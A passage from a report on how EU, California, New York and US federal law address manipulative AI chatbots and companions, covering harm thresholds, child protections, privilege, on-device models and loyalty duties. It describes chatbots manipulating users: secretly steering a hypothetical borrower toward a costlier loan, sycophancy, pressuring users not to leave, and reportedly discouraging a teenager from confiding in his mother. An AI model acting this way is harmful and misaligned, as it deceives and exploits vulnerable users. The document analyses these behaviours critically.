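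Both prohibitions apply to general assistants as well as companion apps. They don't always require proof that a company meant to distort anyone's behaviour, because they cover systems that have this "objective, or the effect". The word "purposefully" leaves room for dispute, but under the European Commission's guidelines of February 2025, which do not bind courts, a system can fall under the ban if it learned manipulative techniques in training. If courts agree, a chatbot that learned to exploit dependent users for their approval could be illegal even if nobody planned it.

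Suppose Dana lives in the EU and a chatbot with a secret commission steers her into the expensive loan. According to the guidelines, heavy debt can count as a specific economic situation, but loneliness cannot, because anyone may experience it. Exploiting her debts could therefore fall under either prohibition, but exploiting her loneliness only under the ban on manipulative techniques. That is odd for a law on chatbots, since lonely people have an obvious reason to confide in them.

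Harm would be harder to establish. The loan costs Dana about $3,500 more than the credit union's would, which might be significant for someone already in debt but not for a wealthier borrower. A companion that keeps someone talking for an extra 82 seconds almost certainly does not cause significant harm. Requiring significant harm keeps the law from banning every pushy sales message, but it leaves out small effects on very large numbers of people.

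A regulator would also have to show that Dana would have decided differently without the manipulation. It couldn't prove that from her transcript, but the law also covers systems that are reasonably likely to cause harm. To test for that, the regulator could run an experiment like those on hidden goals and compare what people chose when the chatbot had the lender's instructions and when it didn't. It would first need a reason to suspect the chatbot and access to those instructions.

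The Act treats ordinary lawful advertising as legitimate, so a clearly labelled loan ad below a conversation about debt would probably not break Article 5 by itself.

Article 50 has no harm threshold, but it only requires companies to ensure that people know they are interacting with an AI, unless this is already obvious. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr designed their AI label to represent this rule, and it had no meaningful effect on persuasion. They suggest borrowing from the EU's rules on political advertising, which require advertisers to name the sponsor and explain how they chose their audience. They argue that such disclosures should be binding and open to audit, since a company could misdescribe its own aims.

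### Companion laws in California and New York

California's legislative staff wrote that SB 243 would address "the emotional manipulation risks posed by companion chatbots" (California Legislature's *SB 243* (2025)). The enacted text, California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), does not forbid manipulating adults. Operators must disclose that a companion is artificial, but only if a reasonable person would otherwise think it was human. They must also have a published protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, and must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service.

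New York State Legislature's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1701* imposes a similar duty to detect and respond to suicidal thoughts. The state also requires a notice that the user is not communicating with a human. The notice must appear at the start of a conversation (at most once a day) and then every three hours, even if the user already knows. Fines help pay for suicide prevention, according to WSHU (2025).

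The crisis referrals could save lives, but the three-hour reminder would reach few people. In the month-long trial of ChatGPT, even the heaviest user averaged 28 minutes a day. Adam Raine allegedly averaged 3.7 hours by March, so he might have seen the reminder once in a long session. It would have told him that ChatGPT was not human, but that was not the main problem when ChatGPT advised him against confiding in his mother.

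California and New York also define AI companions differently. California's definition covers systems "capable of meeting a user's social needs", with human-like features and the ability to sustain a relationship. A warm general assistant with memory could plausibly qualify. New York's law covers systems designed to simulate a relationship by remembering past interactions, asking unprompted questions about emotions and sustaining a dialogue about personal matters. It excludes products designed and marketed mainly for efficiency, research or technical help, so the maker of a general assistant would have a stronger argument that the law does not apply.

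Even in California, it is not settled whether the companion chatbot statute covers assistants such as ChatGPT. *Companion Chatbots* (2026), the Assembly Committee on Judiciary's analysis of a later bill, describes companions as systems "marketed specifically" to provide emotional support and fulfil social needs, although the statute does not mention marketing. But the legislature named that bill after Adam Raine, who used ChatGPT, so legislators presumably expected such assistants to be covered.

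The exemption in California's SB 243 for bots that businesses use only for customer service may matter more here. It makes sense in a law about companion chatbots, but companies have a more obvious reason to build sales bots that steer people. If Dana told the lender's chatbot that she could not face another bill, the law would not protect her.

### Stronger protection for children

California's newer law, SB 1119, deals with manipulation much more directly. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 10 September 2026. The text, which appears in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), calls it Adam's Law and requires operators to take reasonable measures to stop companions from doing any of the following with a child:

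- discouraging the child from telling a professional or suitable adult about health or safety concerns;
- encouraging reliance on the chatbot for emotional support;
- using praise or flattery out of proportion to the context;
- discouraging breaks, or suggesting that the child needs to return often;
- soliciting purchases as necessary to maintain the relationship;
- encouraging the child to conceal their use of the chatbot.

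These rules cover much of the behaviour that researchers and families have described, including sycophancy and pressure to stay when a user tries to leave. They also avoid the main difficulty with Article 5, because prosecutors do not have to show that a particular reply changed a child's decision. Children who sue, however, must prove actual harm, and emotional harm must amount to serious distress.

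Memory is off by default, sessions are limited to one hour and daily use to two hours. Only a parent can change these settings, although the memory rules are somewhat looser from age 16. Operators may not use personal information from a child's conversations to target ads, but they may show a labelled ad based on interest the child expresses in goods or services during the same session. For example, a child who mentions wanting running shoes could see an ad for them.

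Under the California law, when a child's threat of self-harm is credible and imminent, a chatbot operator can either notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's or connect the child directly to a crisis line. The operator must notify a parent, where practicable, if it learns that a child has seriously self-harmed because of conversations with the chatbot. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026) described a stricter rule, reporting that operators must alert parents if a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm.

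The law also seems to leave children with less legal protection for six months. It removes SB 243's extra duties for known minors, including the three-hour reminder, without setting a later date for their removal, so those duties would normally end on 1 January 2027. Most of the replacement duties do not begin until 1 July 2027, though operators could keep the old safeguards voluntarily until then.

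Independent audits start even later. The first are due by 2029, and companies with revenue below $500 million are exempt until 2032. That exemption would probably cover many companion apps. It addresses a concern of the American Innovators Network, which, according to the California State Assembly, argued that the bill placed disproportionate costs on startups. OpenAI supported the law.

New York's legislature passed a bill on minors' use of chatbots in June 2026, according to MultiState's *New York Passes Sweeping AI Legislation Targeting Chatbots and Pricing* (2026). The Tech Oversight Project (2026), a campaign group that supported the bill, wrote that it would stop chatbots from simulating human relationships with children or encouraging them to keep interactions secret, with penalties of up to $25,000 per violation. The state's Business Council objected that the bill defined chatbots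 so broadly that it would effectively shut minors out of essential online tools (Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill*). The bill still needed the governor's approval that month.

Because Dana is an adult, Adam's Law would help only if an operator chose not to check ages, since that operator would have to apply most of the protections to everyone. There are reasonable arguments for leaving adults out, since some want a flattering or romantic companion and a two-hour limit would seriously intrude on their choices. But these arguments don't apply to a secret sales goal, because people can't choose to accept an aim they don't know about.

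### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

The United States has no federal equivalent of Article 5, but the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive practices in most industries. A chatbot that secretly favoured a lender for a fee might be illegal on that basis, whether or not it counted as a companion. To establish deception, the FTC generally has to show that a claim or omission was likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that mattered to their decision. It does not have to prove that the company intended to deceive them.

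In September 2025 the FTC ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to provide information about their companion chatbots. It asked how the companies make money from engagement, test for harm, develop characters, and use or share what people reveal in conversations. The inquiry focused on children and teenagers, but the answers could also help explain what happens to adults who use them.

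These orders require companies to answer questions but do not require them to change their products. The FTC issued them under its power to study an industry without a specific law enforcement purpose, though it can later use what it learns to open a case. A similar study of social media and video companies began in December 2020 and produced a report in September 2024. At the same pace, a report on companion chatbots would appear in mid-2029.

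The inquiry is valuable mainly because it gives access to records that outside researchers usually cannot see, such as a chatbot's instructions, the company's experiments on engagement and its internal discussions of design choices. Those records could help settle whether companies deliberately designed chatbots to try to keep users from leaving when they say goodbye, or merely failed to remove that behavior.

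### Legal privilege for AI conversations

Other proposals would protect what users tell chatbots. In July 2025 Sam Altman argued that people should have the same kind of privacy with an AI as with a therapist. A legal privilege would let users keep such conversations out of court. Recent American rulings allow this only in limited circumstances, if at all.

The argument for a legal privilege covering chatbot conversations resembles the one the US Supreme Court accepted for psychotherapists in *Jaffee v. Redmond* (1996). Therapy depends on patients speaking freely, and fear of disclosure would discourage them. If chatbots give useful support to people who can't get it elsewhere, the same fear could keep them from asking for help. It also seems unfair for a person's legal protection to depend on whether they can afford a therapist.

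People already confide in chatbots without legal privilege, and many do so without firmly trusting that their conversations are confidential. A privilege might therefore encourage less additional disclosure than its supporters expect, while still depriving courts of evidence. Unlike therapists, chatbots also have no professional training, duties or licence to lose. Lawmakers would have to decide whether privilege covers a conversation that moves from a recipe to the user's marriage to tax fraud, and whether to make exceptions for threats to other people.

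AI companies might also use the privilege to hide how their chatbots treated users, if they could invoke it themselves. The Raine family's case depends on Adam's conversations, and a badly designed privilege could make similar cases harder to bring. Letting only users, or their families after a death, control the privilege would largely avoid this problem.

A privilege would also not protect a conversation from most of the people who might see it. It restricts what courts can demand, but it would not by itself stop a company from reading conversations, using them to choose ads or sending their titles to trackers.

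### Keeping conversations on the user's device

Running the model on a person's own phone or computer could protect against more of these risks. If the conversation never leaves the device, the company has nothing to read, sell, leak or hand over to a court. Outside experts can partly check this by watching what the device sends, unlike a promise in a privacy policy.

The main drawback of running a chatbot on a phone is quality, because models small enough to fit there are usually less capable than those in data centres. A weaker model might give worse advice about a debt or miss signs of a crisis. Companies would also find it harder to detect dangerous failures if they could not see any conversations. The device could still show a crisis line's number, but nobody else would know that the user needed help.

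Even when chats are stored locally, an abusive partner might open the phone, and police can seize records in a search, as the FBI did in Heppner's case.

Confidentiality would limit who learns a secret, but it wouldn't stop the chatbot from exploiting the user's trust. An app running entirely on Dana's phone could still contain the instruction to favour the lender, and it could use everything she told it in that conversation without sending any of it to the company. A truthful assurance that nobody else could read the conversation might even make her easier to influence, because it would give her another reason to trust the app.

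### A duty of loyalty

Some legal scholars would instead regulate how companies use that trust. Jack Balkin of Yale proposed in 2016 that companies holding people's personal information should be "information fiduciaries", with some of the same duties as doctors and lawyers. Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog later argued for a broader duty of loyalty, which would forbid companies to use data or design products in ways that conflict with the interests of people who trust them.

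Such a duty would protect people who confide in chatbots better than confidentiality alone would. Dana would not have to show that the chatbot had used her secrets, and perhaps not even that the loan had caused her significant harm. The conflict of interest could be enough if the chatbot had presented itself as her adviser while working for the lender. The duty could also cover sycophancy, since a loyal adviser would not endorse a furious midnight message to earn a thumbs-up.

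Lina Khan, who later chaired the FTC, and David Pozen raised a serious objection in 2019. Company directors already have duties to shareholders, and a business that earns its money from advertising cannot easily put users first. A court might resolve the conflict by requiring only a weak form of loyalty to users, which would leave the business largely unchanged. Supporters can reply that duties to shareholders do not entitle a company to break other laws, but this reply works only if the law clearly states which conflicts it forbids.

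"Best interests" is also a vague standard for a product that hundreds of millions of people use for different purposes. A company afraid of lawsuits might make its chatbot refuse to discuss loans or relationships, which would hurt people with nobody else to ask. A narrower rule could ban undisclosed payments for recommendations and using someone's distress to sell them something. It would leave some harmful influence legal, but companies would know what they had to stop doing.

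Even the narrower rule would be hard to enforce without access to chatbots' instructions. An auditor with access could compare the instructions with the goals operators declared in a register like the one Jiang and colleagues proposed.
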